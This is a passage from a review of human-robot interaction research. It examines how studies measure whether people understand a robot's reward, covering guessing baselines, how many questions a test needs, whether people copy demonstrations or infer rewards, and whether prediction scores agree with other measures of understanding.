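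The same thing could happen in a robot study. If an explanation revealed that one of the abstract shapes in Lee and colleagues' experiment was mud, scores might rise because participants guessed that the robot would avoid mud, without learning the robot's penalty for it. A fair comparison would tell a control group that the shape was mud but give them no other explanation.

Poché and colleagues also recommend including more of the classifier's errors in the test. The equivalent for a robot is a situation where it doesn't do what a sensible person would, such as when it crosses mud that its owner would walk around.

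The sizes of the gains are much less likely to carry over from language models to people. In Hong and Roth's study with volunteers, explanations raised accuracy by about 30 percentage points for a weaker language model, 15 for a stronger one and 2 for people. Part of the difference arose because the language models could decline to guess, which counted as wrong, while people always had to answer.

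In one condition, the weaker model attempted 57% of the questions without explanations and 91% with them. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose only from 84% to 88%, but its overall score rose from 48% to 81%. If each question it declined had earned half a point, as a coin flip would on average, the gain would have been 16 points instead of 33. Any robot test that allows "don't know" should give that answer the score expected from guessing or report it separately.

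The language models also failed to predict what individual people would answer. On the questions that the volunteers also answered, model and human predictions agreed only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for coin flips. A researcher can use a language model to find questions that are too easy to answer without demonstrations, but still needs a no-exposure group of people. Poché and colleagues tested only fairly small models that didn't reason before answering, so larger ones may behave differently.

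Retraining a system can also change the baseline. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to behave more consistently with its own stated rules, and its failure rate on a set of harmful requests fell from 15.0% to 0.5%. If every safe response was a refusal, someone who always predicted "it will refuse" would have been right 85% of the time before the training and 99.5% afterwards, without reading any of the rules. If engineers retrain the delivery robot to avoid mud more often, people's scores may rise because the guess "it avoids mud" is right more often. The researcher has to measure the baselines again before concluding that people understand the new robot better.

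### How many questions does one person need?

Six questions are too few to judge an individual. If the researcher requires four right answers on the driving test, a third of the people who know only the strategy will pass. If the researcher requires all six, almost all of those people will fail, but so will three quarters of the people who are right 80% of the time.

With 18 questions and a pass mark of 13, someone who knows only the strategy has a 5% chance of passing, and someone who is right 80% of the time has an 87% chance. So about 18 questions are enough to separate these two people reasonably well, provided each question is a separate piece of evidence. If the questions were near-copies of the same map, they would mostly test the same belief.

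Choosing better maps shortens the test more than any statistical correction does. Suppose a researcher wants at most a 5% chance of passing someone who always predicts that the robot will avoid mud, and about an 80% chance of passing someone who is right 90% of the time on every kind of map. If 80% of the maps have short detours and the researcher looks only at the total score, the test needs about 80 questions. If half the maps have short detours, eight questions with a pass mark of seven are enough.

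A group needs fewer questions per person, because lucky and unlucky guesses average out. If 30 people who know only the strategy each answer six questions, their average will usually fall within about 7 percentage points of 50%. A group average of 65% would therefore be good evidence that some people know more than the strategy, but it wouldn't show how many. Everyone might be right 65% of the time, or half the group might be right 80% of the time while the other half knows only the strategy.

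Adding participants doesn't make up for having few questions. If a thousand people answered the same six questions, their average score on those six would be precise, but one unusually easy question would still distort it. To estimate how well people would predict the robot in other situations, the researcher has to test more situations as well as more people.

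## How do people arrive at their predictions?

A baseline gives the score that a rule of thumb would earn on a test, but it doesn't show whether anybody uses that rule. Two people may both predict that the delivery robot will go around the mud, one because they have worked out the mud penalty and the other because the robot went around it last time. Their scores will match until their methods give different predictions on some map. Researchers therefore need to find out how people reached their answers to know how well a good score will carry over to new maps.

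### Inferring, copying and following a script

Teaching programs like the one by Lee and colleagues assume that people infer a reward and then plan with it. For the delivery robot, a person would go through these steps:

1. Look at the route the robot took and think of others it could have taken.
2. Rule out every mud penalty that would have made one of those other routes better.
3. Think of the possible routes on the new map.
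4. Work out what each route is worth under one of the remaining penalties.
5. Predict the route that is worth the most.

Cognitive scientists call this *inverse planning*. *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* describes the observer as having a model of how a roughly rational agent plans, and using it in reverse to infer which preferences and beliefs probably caused an action.

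Copying is much less work, because the person only has to find the most similar example and never asks why the robot acted as it did. Lage and colleagues took this idea from a psychological theory that people classify new objects by how similar they are to objects they remember.

People might also work out a routine that the robot follows. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much everyday behaviour follows scripts such as "wait for the green light, then go". An observer who knows that script can predict what a pedestrian will do without knowing where they are heading. Jha and colleagues represent a script as a short computer program with a few internal states and rules for switching between them. A script for the delivery robot might be "Walk forward. If there is mud ahead and the cell beside it is clear, step aside and walk past. Otherwise keep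 going."

Suppose a person has seen the robot detour around a single mud cell and walk straight through a strip of mud three cells wide. All three procedures fit both demonstrations. They come apart on these two maps, where going around adds four steps:

| New map | Infers a reward | Copies | Uses the script |
|---|---|---|---|
| strip three cells wide and two deep | around | through | through |
| single mud cell with a wall on each side | through | around | through |

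The person who infers a reward concludes that a four-step detour is worth taking to avoid two mud cells but not one. The person who copies judges by how the mud looks. The person following the script finds no clear cell beside the mud on either map. Only the first person gets both answers right. Each procedure gives a different pair of answers, so the researcher can tell which one a person used without asking.

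### Copying a doctor

Lage and colleagues came closest to running such a test. They recruited 147 people online and assigned about half of them an agent that treats simulated HIV patients and the rest an agent that moves around a grid of coloured tiles. After a quiz on the instructions, participants saw demonstrations of the agent's choices, practised on three predictions and then made nine more, with a bonus for doing well. They then briefly described how they had made their predictions.

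In the HIV task, each demonstration was a bar chart of six blood-test results with the agent's treatment written above it. The agent could give either of two drugs, both or neither. Lage and colleagues disguised the names of the disease, drugs and tests, so medical knowledge was no help.

One researcher sorted the descriptions by method and a second checked the sorting. In the HIV task, 78% of participants described copying, typically by looking for the chart most similar to the new one. Only one person's description counted as reward inference. That person said which bars treatment A was meant to lower and which to raise.

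The answers themselves point the same way. Some participants saw demonstrations that Lage and colleagues had selected to help a program that copies, and the rest saw demonstrations selected to help a program that infers a reward. Here are the average scores of people and programs on the same nine questions:

| | Demonstrations selected for copying | Demonstrations selected for reward inference |
|---|---|---|
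| *HIV treatment* | | |
| Copying program | 67% | 33% |
| Reward program | 33% | 78% |
| People | 45% | 33% |
| *Grid world* | | |
| Copying program | 78% | 11% |
| Reward program | 22% | 100% |
| People | 38% | 37% |

People in the HIV task did worse with the demonstrations in the right-hand column (p < 0.001), and so did the copying program. If people had been inferring a reward, they should have done better with those demonstrations. This result is stronger evidence of copying than people's own descriptions, because it doesn't depend on them knowing how they reached their answers.

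However, people had little choice but to copy, because planning a treatment requires knowing how each drug changes six blood values over time. Lage and colleagues picked this task partly because they expected that to make reward inference difficult. People may predict differently when they are able to plan, as with a robot on a map whose rules they know.

People also copied badly, scoring 45% with the same demonstrations that the copying program used to score 67%. Random guessing would score 25% on average. Some participants compared the heights of the bars and others compared the overall shape of the chart, and two charts can match in one respect but not the other.

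### Heading for the blue square

In the grid world, the agent's reward depended only on the colour of the tile it was on. The five colours were worth 100, 10, 0, −10 and −100. Participants knew that only colour mattered, and they predicted whether the agent would stop or move in one of four directions.

Of the participants, 27% described something like reward inference and 15% described copying. The remaining descriptions, such as "just a gut feeling", were too vague to classify. Those who described reward inference scored 66% on average and those who described copying scored 27%, with chance at 20%. The difference was significant (p < 0.001), although the groups had only 20 and 11 people.

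The descriptions make it less clear whether this is good evidence that inferring the reward leads to better predictions. Lage and colleagues printed all of them, and 16 of the 20 in the reward group mention blue squares. Most say the agent takes the shortest path to one and stops there. Only one mentions ranking the colours, and none mentions a colour the agent avoids.

"It goes to the nearest blue square" describes a very simple reward, a goal with no trade-off. Someone using this rule would predict that the agent crosses a tile worth −100 if it lay on the shortest path. The equivalent rule for the delivery robot, "it takes the shortest path to the destination", leaves out mud. Lage and colleagues didn't calculate what the blue-square rule would score on their nine questions, so the 66% may show only that these people noticed where the agent was going.

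The group averages in the table also fit more than one explanation. Participants scored 38% with one set of demonstrations and 37% with the other. They would get the same scores if 30% of them copied as well as the copying program did, 25% inferred the reward as well as the reward-inference program did, and 45% guessed. In that case, however, the people who described reward inference should have scored about 100% with the demonstrations selected for it and 22% with the others. Lage and colleagues found no difference between the two sets in that group. This would make sense if these people only needed to see the agent stop on blue a few times, which either set could show them.

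The low score of the people who described copying is just as hard to interpret. Eleven people guessing at random on nine questions each would average 27% or more about one time in twenty. The people who described copying also used a different method from the program, which compared each tile and its neighbours with the demonstrated ones. They wrote that they followed the arrows on nearby tiles or did whatever the agent had done on tiles of the same colour. They may have copied because they had failed to spot a goal, in which case copying would be a result of their difficulty as well as a cause of it.

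### Seeing one strategy and expecting it again

In their study of the self-driving car, Huang and colleagues found a mistake that looks like copying. Participants watched the car drive and then answered the six four-option questions, which the researchers scored on accuracy and confidence together.

The groups differed in which examples they saw. For one group, a program selected examples on the assumption that people infer the reward exactly, by ruling out every objective under which the trajectory they saw isn't the best. Such a learner needs only one well-chosen example, so this group saw only one. For five other groups, the program assumed that people judge an objective by how closely the behaviour it would produce matches what they saw. These five versions differed in whether a close match meant a similar reward, similar positions on the road or the same strategy, and in whether a poor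 match ruled out an objective or just made it less likely.

In follow-up studies, one group saw eight random examples and two groups saw examples that covered every strategy. Altogether, 242 people remained after Huang and colleagues excluded those who couldn't name the car's two possible goals. The main comparisons came out as follows:

| Comparison of scores | p |
|---|---|
| best approximate version against exact version | 0.025 |
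| best approximate version against random examples | 0.23 |
| best approximate version with all strategies covered against random examples | 0.049 |
| random examples with all strategies covered against random examples | 0.159 |

The evidence that any of these methods beats random examples is weak. The only significant result has a p-value just under the usual threshold of 0.05, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't corrected for the number of comparisons they made. They also report a marginal overall benefit from covering every strategy (p = 0.07), but their test statistic, F(1,107) = 1.82, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.18.

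People clearly don't infer rewards exactly. In the study, their scores depended on which examples they had seen, whereas a simulated learner that inferred rewards exactly identified the car's objective equally well from every set of examples, including the random one. The best version of the program measured closeness by position on the road and the worst by reward, which suggests that people judge a trajectory by how it looks. But the differences between the three measures weren't quite significant (p = 0.07).

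People's scores hardly correlated with the number of examples they had seen (r = 0.03), but depended on whether those examples showed the right strategy. For a test question in which the car merges behind another car, Huang and colleagues counted the examples that had shown it merging behind. If there were none, they used the negative of the number that had shown it merging ahead, because those examples seemed to mislead people. This measure correlated strongly with the score on the question (r = 0.83).

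That correlation probably overstates the effect, because it is between group averages, which usually correlate more strongly than individual answers do. Huang and colleagues also devised the count after noticing the pattern in the same data, which made a strong correlation more likely. Even so, a pattern this strong is unlikely to be due to chance.

Copying would explain it. Someone who has only seen the car merge ahead will find that the most similar example is always a merge ahead. But reward inference can produce the same mistake if the person allows for the robot sometimes choosing a worse route. To see how, take a person who thinks the delivery robot's mud penalty is equally likely to be 3 or 10 and then watches it take a two-step detour. By Bayes' rule,

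P(penalty | detour) ∝ P(detour | penalty) × P(penalty)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". A common assumption, which Huang and colleagues used in one of their versions, is that the probability of a route is proportional to e raised to the power of its reward. If the direct route is the only alternative, a robot with a penalty of 3 then takes the detour 73% of the time, and a robot with a penalty of 10 takes it almost always. One detour therefore raises the probability of the higher penalty from 50% to 58%, and five detours raise it to 83%.

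This person will soon expect the robot to avoid mud nearly everywhere, even though they are reasoning about its reward the whole time. Someone who assumed that the robot never slips would stay at 50%, because the detour is the best route under either penalty. Similarly, a participant who expects the car to always merge ahead may have concluded that it is aggressive.

People who had seen no examples from a type of situation predicted the car's behaviour better than those who had seen only the opposite strategy, which suggests something closer to copying. If people were learning how much weight the car gives to safety, the merging examples should also have affected what they expected when another car was tailgating, but the pattern held within each type of situation. This evidence isn't decisive, because Huang and colleagues didn't test how far beliefs carried over from one type to another.

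Huang and colleagues doubted that reward inference could fully explain the results. They suggested that people might learn the policy directly, use more features than the researchers assumed, or first decide which strategy the car will follow and then pick the most likely trajectory for that strategy. The last idea fits Parekh and colleagues' earlier finding that people seem to recognise a general manoeuvre and extrapolate from it.

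### Explaining each answer

Narayan asked people for their reasons while they were still learning. Her 39 participants learned about the delivery robot and the skateboard robot from demonstrations and took practice tests. A control group of 14 only predicted the robot's route. Another 13 also explained each prediction. The remaining 12 saw a wrong route, explained what was wrong with it, and then predicted the route themselves and explained their prediction.

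These 25 people wrote 363 explanations, which two coders sorted into five categories. The coders counted an explanation as reward reasoning if it referred to features of the map, their penalties and the trade-offs between them. One participant wrote that a detour to a green hexagon, which stood for a recharging station, was too long to be worth it, and another was "testing my theory of green's value". The coders counted an explanation as copying if it referred to earlier examples, as in "I simply followed the demonstration I was given previously".

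Narayan then classified each person by the kind of explanation they gave most often:

| Most frequent explanation | People |
|---|---|
| reward reasoning | 15 |
| restating the task or its instructions | 4 |
| saying how confident or confused they were | 3 |
| copying | 2 |
| other | 1 |

The reward reasoners scored best in most comparisons, both straight after the lessons and in a second test a day or so later, though the single person in the "other" category sometimes beat them. Narayan reports no significance test for these differences, and averages over two, three or four people can easily differ by chance. Having to explain answers or correct wrong routes made no significant difference to people's scores.

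Only two of Narayan's 25 participants described mostly copying, whereas more than three quarters of the participants in the HIV task described copying. Differences between the tasks explain much of this gap. Narayan's participants could see the whole map, knew how the robot moved and received lessons that introduced one trade-off at a time. When they made a mistake in practice, they saw the best route next to their own. Lessons like these very likely got people thinking about trade-offs.

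The coding was also uncertain. The two coders agreed on 78% of the 72 explanations they both read. Corrected for chance agreement, this is a *Cohen's kappa* of 0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. The reward reasoning category is also broad. "It goes around yellow because yellow is bad" could count because it mentions a feature and its penalty, but the person may only be thinking of the rule that the robot avoids mud.

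### Predicting agents that follow scripts

The studies by Lage, Huang and Narayan had no category for scripts. Jha and colleagues tested how well people predict agents that follow scripts. They wrote ten programs for agents in a grid world with coloured blocks. Some agents followed simple routines, such as moving left until they hit a wall and then right until they hit another. Others planned ahead, for example to carry a green block to a corner.

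Ten people then acted out the ten behaviours from a description, and 25 others watched the first 20 moves of a run and predicted the next five. In another study, people predicted the moves of the programmed agents themselves. Jha and colleagues compared these predictions with those of their system, ROTE, which has a language model write many small programs that might explain the moves so far. ROTE gives more weight to the programs that fit those moves better and predicts by weighted vote.

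ROTE and the human predictors didn't differ significantly in overall accuracy across the ten behaviours. When predicting human players, ROTE did better on some repetitive behaviours, such as moving in an L shape. People did better when the player had a goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner, or patrolled the edge of the grid clockwise.

If people mainly predicted by working out scripts, they should do well on the simplest ones. But they did better on several tasks with a goal, which suggests they look for what an agent is trying to achieve. The comparison is imperfect because people had seen three complete runs by the same agent beforehand and ROTE hadn't. Jha and colleagues also point out that the distinction between routines and goals doesn't explain all the differences, and they leave open whether people reason with anything like ROTE's programs.

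Two of their agents show that a script can be hard to tell from a reward. One follows the wall clockwise, turning whenever it can go no further. The other visits the four corners in turn and plans its path to avoid coloured blocks, because touching one carries a penalty. The two behave much alike when no blocks are near the wall, and someone who has worked out the wall-following script will predict both. If a block lies next to the wall, the second agent swerves around it and the script no longer predicts its path. In a prediction test, that block helps distinguish people who know only the script from people who understand the reward, as the second layer of mud did in the earlier example.

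### Evidence from cognitive science

Psychologists have studied how people interpret moving agents since Heider and Simmel showed in 1944 that people see social relationships in simple animated shapes. *Relational visual representations underlie human social interaction recognition* reports that inverse planning models had best matched people's judgements of such scenes. These models have to compare what happens with simulations of many possible goals, which often takes too much computation for real scenes. The rival account is that people use visual cues, such as how the agents move relative to each other, without thinking about goals.

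Both accounts may be partly right. *Bottom-up and generative computations uniquely explain neural responses across the social brain* compares a model that uses only visual relations with one that simulates the agents' mental states, and finds that each explains brain responses that the other doesn't. A person watching a robot could similarly form a quick impression from its movement and think about its objective only when that impression isn't enough. However, these experiments concern judgements such as whether two shapes are cooperating. Predicting a route through mud also requires planning, which visual cues can't replace.

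*Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain* separates copying other people's choices from inference more clearly. Participants watched two agents choose between three slot machines that paid out in food, but couldn't see which food came out. One agent liked the same foods as the participant and the other had different tastes, so copying works well with the first agent but poorly with the second. The participants' own choices fitted a model in which they inferred what each machine paid out and then chose for themselves.

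This is good evidence that people can go beyond copying when copying would fail, and it comes from their choices rather than their descriptions. But the participants knew what the agents liked and had to work out what the machines offered, which is the reverse of the problem a robot's user has. In the delivery robot example, they would know that the robot avoids mud and infer from its detour that there was mud ahead. The user can see the mud and has to work out how strongly the robot avoids it.

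### Can people say how they did it?

Much of the evidence from Lage's grid world and Narayan's lessons depends on what people said about their reasoning. Such reports warrant caution because Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, found that practice made people better at controlling a simulated system but no better at answering questions about it.

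*Studying Different Tasks of Implicit Learning across Multiple Test Sessions* describes one such task, in which people run a sugar factory. On each turn, participants set the number of workers to try to produce 9,000 tons of sugar. The output depends on the number of workers, the previous turn's output and a small random error, but nobody tells the participants this. They can learn to stay close to the target without being able to state the rule.

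If people can sense where a robot is heading without being able to put it into words, some of those who give vague explanations may have understood quite a lot. This may be true of some participants in Lage's grid-world study, where more than half of the descriptions were too vague to classify.

Researchers disagree about what the factory results mean. In some experiments, the people who controlled the system best were worse than others at answering questions about it, which suggested that people learn in two separate ways that interfere with each other. Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995) questioned this interpretation in *Negative correlations between control performance and verbalizable knowledge*. A simpler possible explanation is that someone who hits the target early keeps seeing the same few situations, and so has less to report about the others. *Can Dynamic Control Task Knowledge be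 Communicated?* (1997) adds that it is difficult to establish whether knowledge is explicit, and examines whether people can pass on what they have learned.

In the factory experiments, researchers measured what participants consciously knew partly by asking them multiple-choice questions about what the factory would do. If people can run a factory well and still fail such questions, then someone who works smoothly alongside a robot could also fail a prediction test.

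Conversely, people may give a tidy explanation that had nothing to do with their answers. Someone who picked "around" on a hunch can look at the map afterwards, see that the detour was short, and give that as the reason. Lage and colleagues asked for one description after twelve predictions, by which time some people had changed their approach. One participant began by imitating the demonstrations and later ranked the colours, but was coded in the reward group.

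The wording of the questions also affects the answers. In *Can you see how I learn?* (2025), observers described learning robots' goals, knowledge and decisions, but the questions had asked about those themes. Even so, one observer answered "I'm not sure this robot has any idea of a goal in mind". An open question, such as Lage and colleagues' "How did you decide which action the agent will take in each scenario?", is less leading but gets many vague answers.

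Narayan avoided some of these problems by collecting the explanations during practice, before the final tests, so people couldn't have invented them to justify their final answers. But having to explain an answer may change how a person thinks. Someone who would have copied may start looking for a reason as soon as they see the text box. Narayan found no sign that this affected scores when compared with a control group that didn't have to explain its answers, but nobody knows how the people in that group reasoned.

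The objection therefore does little to weaken the finding that people copied in the HIV task, because their scores changed with the demonstrations as they would if people were copying. It matters much more for the claim that people who reason about the reward predict best, which rests on participants' descriptions in both Lage's grid world and Narayan's study. Someone who has understood the agent will find it easier to describe its goal, so good predictions and good descriptions would go together even if people wrote the descriptions afterwards to fit their predictions.

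Researchers can avoid much of this problem by classifying people by their answers. They can include several maps like the two in the table at the start, where inferring, copying and following a script each lead to different predictions, and see which set of predictions each person's answers match best. If people also explain some of their answers, researchers can check how often the explanations agree with the pattern of answers. In Lage's data, that check casts doubt on the label "reward inference", because the people given that label didn't depend on the demonstrations the way the reward program did.

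### Do heuristics predict well?

These studies suggest that people who rely on heuristics instead of understanding the robot can sometimes predict its behaviour better than chance, but not that they predict it well. People who copied in the HIV task did better than random guessing, at least with suitable demonstrations, but they were still wrong more often than right. In the grid world, people who described copying hardly beat chance. Only two people in Narayan's study mainly copied, and Huang and colleagues used a score that combined accuracy with confidence, so it doesn't show how often people were right.

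Part of the reason is that the nine HIV questions were hard to answer by copying. On all the HIV states outside the demonstrations, the copying program scored 89% with the examples selected for it, compared with 67% on the nine test questions. In the grid world, it scored 63% on the full set. Copying can therefore predict an agent well in some tasks, and a person who copied carefully might do well in everyday situations, though no experiment here has shown people doing so.

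Expecting the agent to head for the nearest blue square is the best candidate for a heuristic that works, though Lage and colleagues counted it as reward inference. People who did this were right about two thirds of the time, far more often than those who copied. It could be called a heuristic or a partial grasp of the reward, depending on the range of situations one cares about. Thinking about the agent's objective helped people, even when they considered only one of the five colours.

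## Do prediction scores respond to teaching and agree with other measures?

People who described the robot's objective tended to predict its behaviour best, but they may have written their descriptions to fit their answers. Teaching is another way to check the test. If a prediction test is *valid*, meaning that it measures understanding of the reward, scores should rise when people learn about the reward, stay up after the lesson, and agree with other measures of the same knowledge.

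A rise in prediction scores after a lesson is weak evidence by itself that people understand the robot's objective better, because they have usually seen more examples to copy, and many have also practised the kind of question on the test.

### Watching a robot arm reach

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Familiarization to Robot Motion*, studied a robot called HERB as it reached for a bottle on a table. HERB's planner looks for the movement with the lowest penalty, based on how much the arm's joints move and how close the arm comes to obstacles. This is equivalent to maximising a reward equal to the negative of the penalty.

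Twenty-five people recruited online answered the same six questions before and after a video lesson that showed HERB reaching for the bottle in 13 different places. For each question, they imagined and described the movement, then watched three videos and chose the one that matched what they had expected, or said that none did. Two questions repeated situations from the lesson, two changed the arm's starting position or added an obstacle, and two put the bottle somewhere new, at the limits of the task.

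Overall accuracy rose from 62% before the lesson to 77% afterwards. Accuracy afterwards was 84% for the repeated situations but had not improved for the new bottle positions. Copying would produce this pattern, but the evidence is weak because each kind of situation had only 50 answers before the lesson and 50 after, and the gains didn't differ significantly between the three kinds.

Practice may also explain some of the improvement, since no control group took the test twice without the lesson. Participants never learned the right answers, which limits how much practice could help. But Dragan and Srinivasa acknowledge that the first test may have drawn people's attention to the situations they would see again.

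A repeat of the experiment kept the same arm and task and changed only the weights, penalising wrist movement more and shoulder movement less, which is contrary to how people reach. A new group of 24 people started at 34%, about what guessing among the three videos would give, and reached only 48%. Much of the first group's 62% must therefore have come from what people already expected of an arm rather than from anything they knew about this robot.

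That expectation was hard to change. On questions where the natural movement was one of the wrong options, people still chose it 48% of the time after the lesson, and chose the right option 43% of the time. People who saw 21 videos did no better than those who saw 13, and people who saw 29 did worse, particularly on situations from the lesson itself. The drop was significant in one analysis and marginal in another. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that, with so many examples, people may have stopped remembering individual cases and formed a general but less accurate idea of the movement. If so, people's scores fell as they moved from copying towards understanding.

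### Which examples help?

In *Evaluating Critical Points in Trajectories*, Li, Scalise and colleagues (2017) kept the number of examples fixed and varied their content. In an online study, they showed 90 people a robot's route across each of 16 maps of a park made of grass and rock tiles. After each route, participants set a slider for each terrain, from "strongly avoid" to "strongly prefer". They then drew the route they expected the robot to take on a new map and rated their confidence.

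On six of the maps, the robot had a terrain preference, with a penalty of 1 for each preferred tile and 10 for each non-preferred tile. Li and colleagues varied the number of turns in the robot's routes on these maps and the number of *compromise points*, where the robot steps onto non-preferred terrain because every alternative would be worse overall.

People understood the robot's preference better and predicted new routes more accurately when the example had more turns and fewer compromises. When the robot had no preference, extra turns and simulated compromises both worsened people's understanding, perhaps because people looked for a reason behind arbitrary choices.

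The harm from compromises suggests that people didn't consider what else the robot could have done. To create a compromise, Li and colleagues ran a band of rock across the whole map, so the robot had to cross it somewhere. Because the crossing was unavoidable, an ideal observer wouldn't infer from it whether the robot's objective penalises rock, but many participants seem to have inferred that it doesn't.

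Having more examples to copy can't explain these differences, because every map came with exactly one route. Practice is harder to rule out, because everyone saw the 16 maps in the same order and had more practice by the time they reached the later ones.

The study is also useful because it used sliders to measure what people understood about the reward and drawings to measure how well they predicted behaviour, and both became more accurate with the same kinds of example. But neither measure required much knowledge of the weights. With costs of 1 and 10, someone who knew only that the robot prefers grass would often draw a good route.

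### Letting people ask, and testing them as they learn

People may learn faster if they can ask about whatever confuses them. Qian and Unhelkar (2022), in *Evaluating the Role of Interactivity on Improving Transparency in Autonomous Agents*, built a program that chooses examples of a robot's behaviour and also lets the user pick any situation and see what the robot would do. One of their robots, which does rescue work, avoids a pond and puts out a fire before it clears debris or picks up a patient. In experiments with three tasks, using both methods improved people's knowledge more than chosen examples alone. People also formed an accurate picture of the robot in less time with interactive teaching, and they preferred it.

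Qian and Unhelkar define a user's knowledge as

K = (number of states where the user's expected action matches the robot's) / (number of all states)

Someone who asked about every state and remembered the answers would have K = 1 without knowing why the robot acts as it does. The questions users can ask are also the same as in a single-action prediction test. A higher K is therefore good evidence that people have learned the policy, but a researcher would have to test them on states they hadn't asked about to show that they have learned the reward.

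Lee and colleagues (2024) let the program ask the questions instead. They divided 204 people into three equal groups, all of which learned about the delivery robot and the skateboard robot:

- One group only watched demonstrations.
- Another also took a test after each lesson and saw the correct route if they got it wrong.
- The last group had those tests too, and after a mistake got an extra demonstration and further tests until they applied the missed trade-off correctly.

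Mean regret on the final test was 0.42 for the group that saw only demonstrations, 0.29 for the middle group and 0.24 for the group that received the full programme. The full programme cut regret by 43% compared with demonstrations alone (p = 0.027). Most of the difference came from the skateboard robot, for which regret fell from 0.62 to 0.33. The middle group did not differ significantly from either of the others.

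Extra examples are an unlikely explanation. The median number of demonstrations and tests combined was the same in every group, so the people who only watched saw more demonstrations. But each correction also showed a best route, so it could serve as an example. The program chose tests that looked unlike the demonstrations, which made copying harder, and the six final maps were new to everyone.

Practice with the test format is a more serious alternative explanation. The demonstration group took no tests during its lessons, while the other groups drew routes and saw their mistakes. If the averages are taken at face value, 0.13 of the 0.18 improvement came from the tests and corrections that the middle group also had. But corrections teach people about the reward as well as the format. Separating the two effects would have required a control group that practised on a robot with different penalties.

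### Predicting a robot you have taught

In *Demonstration Based Explainable AI for Learning from Demonstration Methods*, 26 students and staff at Monash University steered a simulated robot to one of two goals, five runs at a time, and the robot inferred a reward from those runs. After each set of five runs, one group watched five of the robot's own attempts, while the other group saw none until the end.

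Both groups predicted the robot's next action from five positions, and where it would end up from another five. They did this after their first lesson and again after their last. Their average numbers of right answers out of five were:

| | After the first lesson | After the last lesson |
|---|---|---|
| *Next action* | | |
| Did not see the robot's attempts | 1.54 | 3.31 |
| Saw the robot's attempts | 2.31 | 4.00 |
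| *Where it ends up* | | |
| Did not see the robot's attempts | 1.90 | 3.90 |
| Saw the robot's attempts | 3.30 | 4.80 |

(The figures in the lower half leave out six people because of a data-processing error.)

Every score rose significantly, but the robot had changed too. It had learned little after one lesson, and by the end it mostly did what its teacher wanted. People could therefore have improved their scores just by assuming that their teaching had worked. One participant who hadn't seen the robot's attempts said they improved because they could remember how they had trained it.

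The final test was also easier to guess correctly. By then, in the group that saw the robot's attempts, every robot reached a goal from 100% of starting positions, and participants could see this percentage during the task. They could therefore rule out "neither goal", which raises the expected score for guessing from a third to a half.

The scores after the first lesson allow a fairer comparison, because both groups had taught their robots in the same way up to then. People who had just taught the robot but not watched it got 1.90 goals right, hardly more than the 1.67 expected from guessing, so knowing the intended objective barely helped them predict the learned one. Watching five attempts raised the score to 3.30. Some of that gain may come from memory, since the test positions were random and a few may have been on a path the person had just seen.

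None of these results shows that the knowledge lasts. The people who watched HERB spent about 50 minutes on the whole study, so they took the second test soon after the videos. Narayan tested her participants again a day or so after their lessons, but someone who buys a delivery robot may not face an awkward trade-off for months. A delayed test might also help distinguish understanding from copying, because one mud penalty is probably easier to remember than a dozen separate routes.

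### Four ways to ask about a reward

To find out whether prediction scores agree with other evidence, researchers need other measures. Some studies have collected more than one. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, had participants predict what a game-playing program would do and also describe how it made decisions. But there was no standard set of measures, so Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, proposed one with four parts:

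- People describe in their own words how the robot makes decisions.
- They pick the features that matter from a list that includes some irrelevant ones, and give each a weight.
- They choose the best of several trajectories by the robot's reward.
- They produce the trajectory that they think is best by that reward.

The last two are close to the prediction tests described earlier. The first two ask about the reward itself, and Sanneman and Shah score both by overlap:

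score = (items in both lists) / (items in either list)

One list holds the robot's features and their order of importance, and the other holds the features and order the person gave. For the delivery robot, the correct list has three items: steps, mud, and the fact that a mud cell counts for more than a step. Someone who writes only "it avoids mud" has one of the three and scores 0.33.

This measure can disagree with a prediction test even when both work as intended. Suppose the prediction test has one mud cell on every map, with equal numbers of two-step and four-step detours:

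| What the person believes | Overlap score | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Steps and mud both count, and the mud penalty is 3 | 1 | 100% |
| Steps and mud both count, and the mud penalty is 30 | 1 | 50% |
| It goes around mud if that adds at most two steps | 0.67 | 100% |
| It avoids mud | 0.33 | 50% |

The overlap score depends only on the order of the weights, so it doesn't distinguish a penalty of 3 from one of 30. The prediction test does, but a person who follows the two-step rule can still get full marks on it. A person can therefore score high on one measure and low on the other without having answered carelessly.

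The proposed score for drawn trajectories needs a correction. It divides regret by the reward of the best trajectory and subtracts the result from 1:

score = 1 − (R(ξ*) − R(ξ̂)) / R(ξ*)

This formula works if the best reward is positive, but the delivery robot's rewards are all negative. When its best route is worth −7 and a person draws one worth −8, the formula gives 1.14, which is higher than the score of 1 for a perfect answer. Dividing by the absolute value of the best reward instead gives a more sensible 0.86.

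Sanneman and Shah later compared reward explanations in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022). When rewards had more features, people understood them less well and found the work more demanding. Stating the reward directly was effective whether it had few features or many. Summaries that combined several features into broader concepts were the next most effective method, and in complex settings they were also associated with a lower workload.

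So measured understanding does respond to teaching the reward, but the choice of measures may favour some teaching methods. People who have just read the weights can repeat them when a researcher asks what the robot cares about, and people who have just watched demonstrations can copy them in a prediction test. This could partly explain why Lee, who scored only predictions in his main comparison, found that people learned less from the weights than from demonstrations with tests.

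### Two kinds of alignment

In *Transparent Value Alignment*, Sanneman (2023) tested four measures of how well a person's idea of a reward matches a robot's. She analysed participants' scores using *factor analysis*, a statistical method for finding a few underlying quantities that explain why some scores rise and fall together. The analysis pointed to two such quantities. *Feature alignment* is how similar the person's features and weights are to the robot's. *Policy alignment* is how similar the person's policy is to the robot's for a given reward function.

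If policy alignment and understanding of the reward are separate, a prediction score mainly measures policy alignment. It would still give some evidence of how well people understand the reward, to the extent that people who are good at one are good at the other. If the correlation between the two were 0.5, for example, differences in one would account for only a quarter of the variation in the other (0.5² = 0.25), and a researcher who selected the best predictors would include many people with the wrong reward weights in mind.

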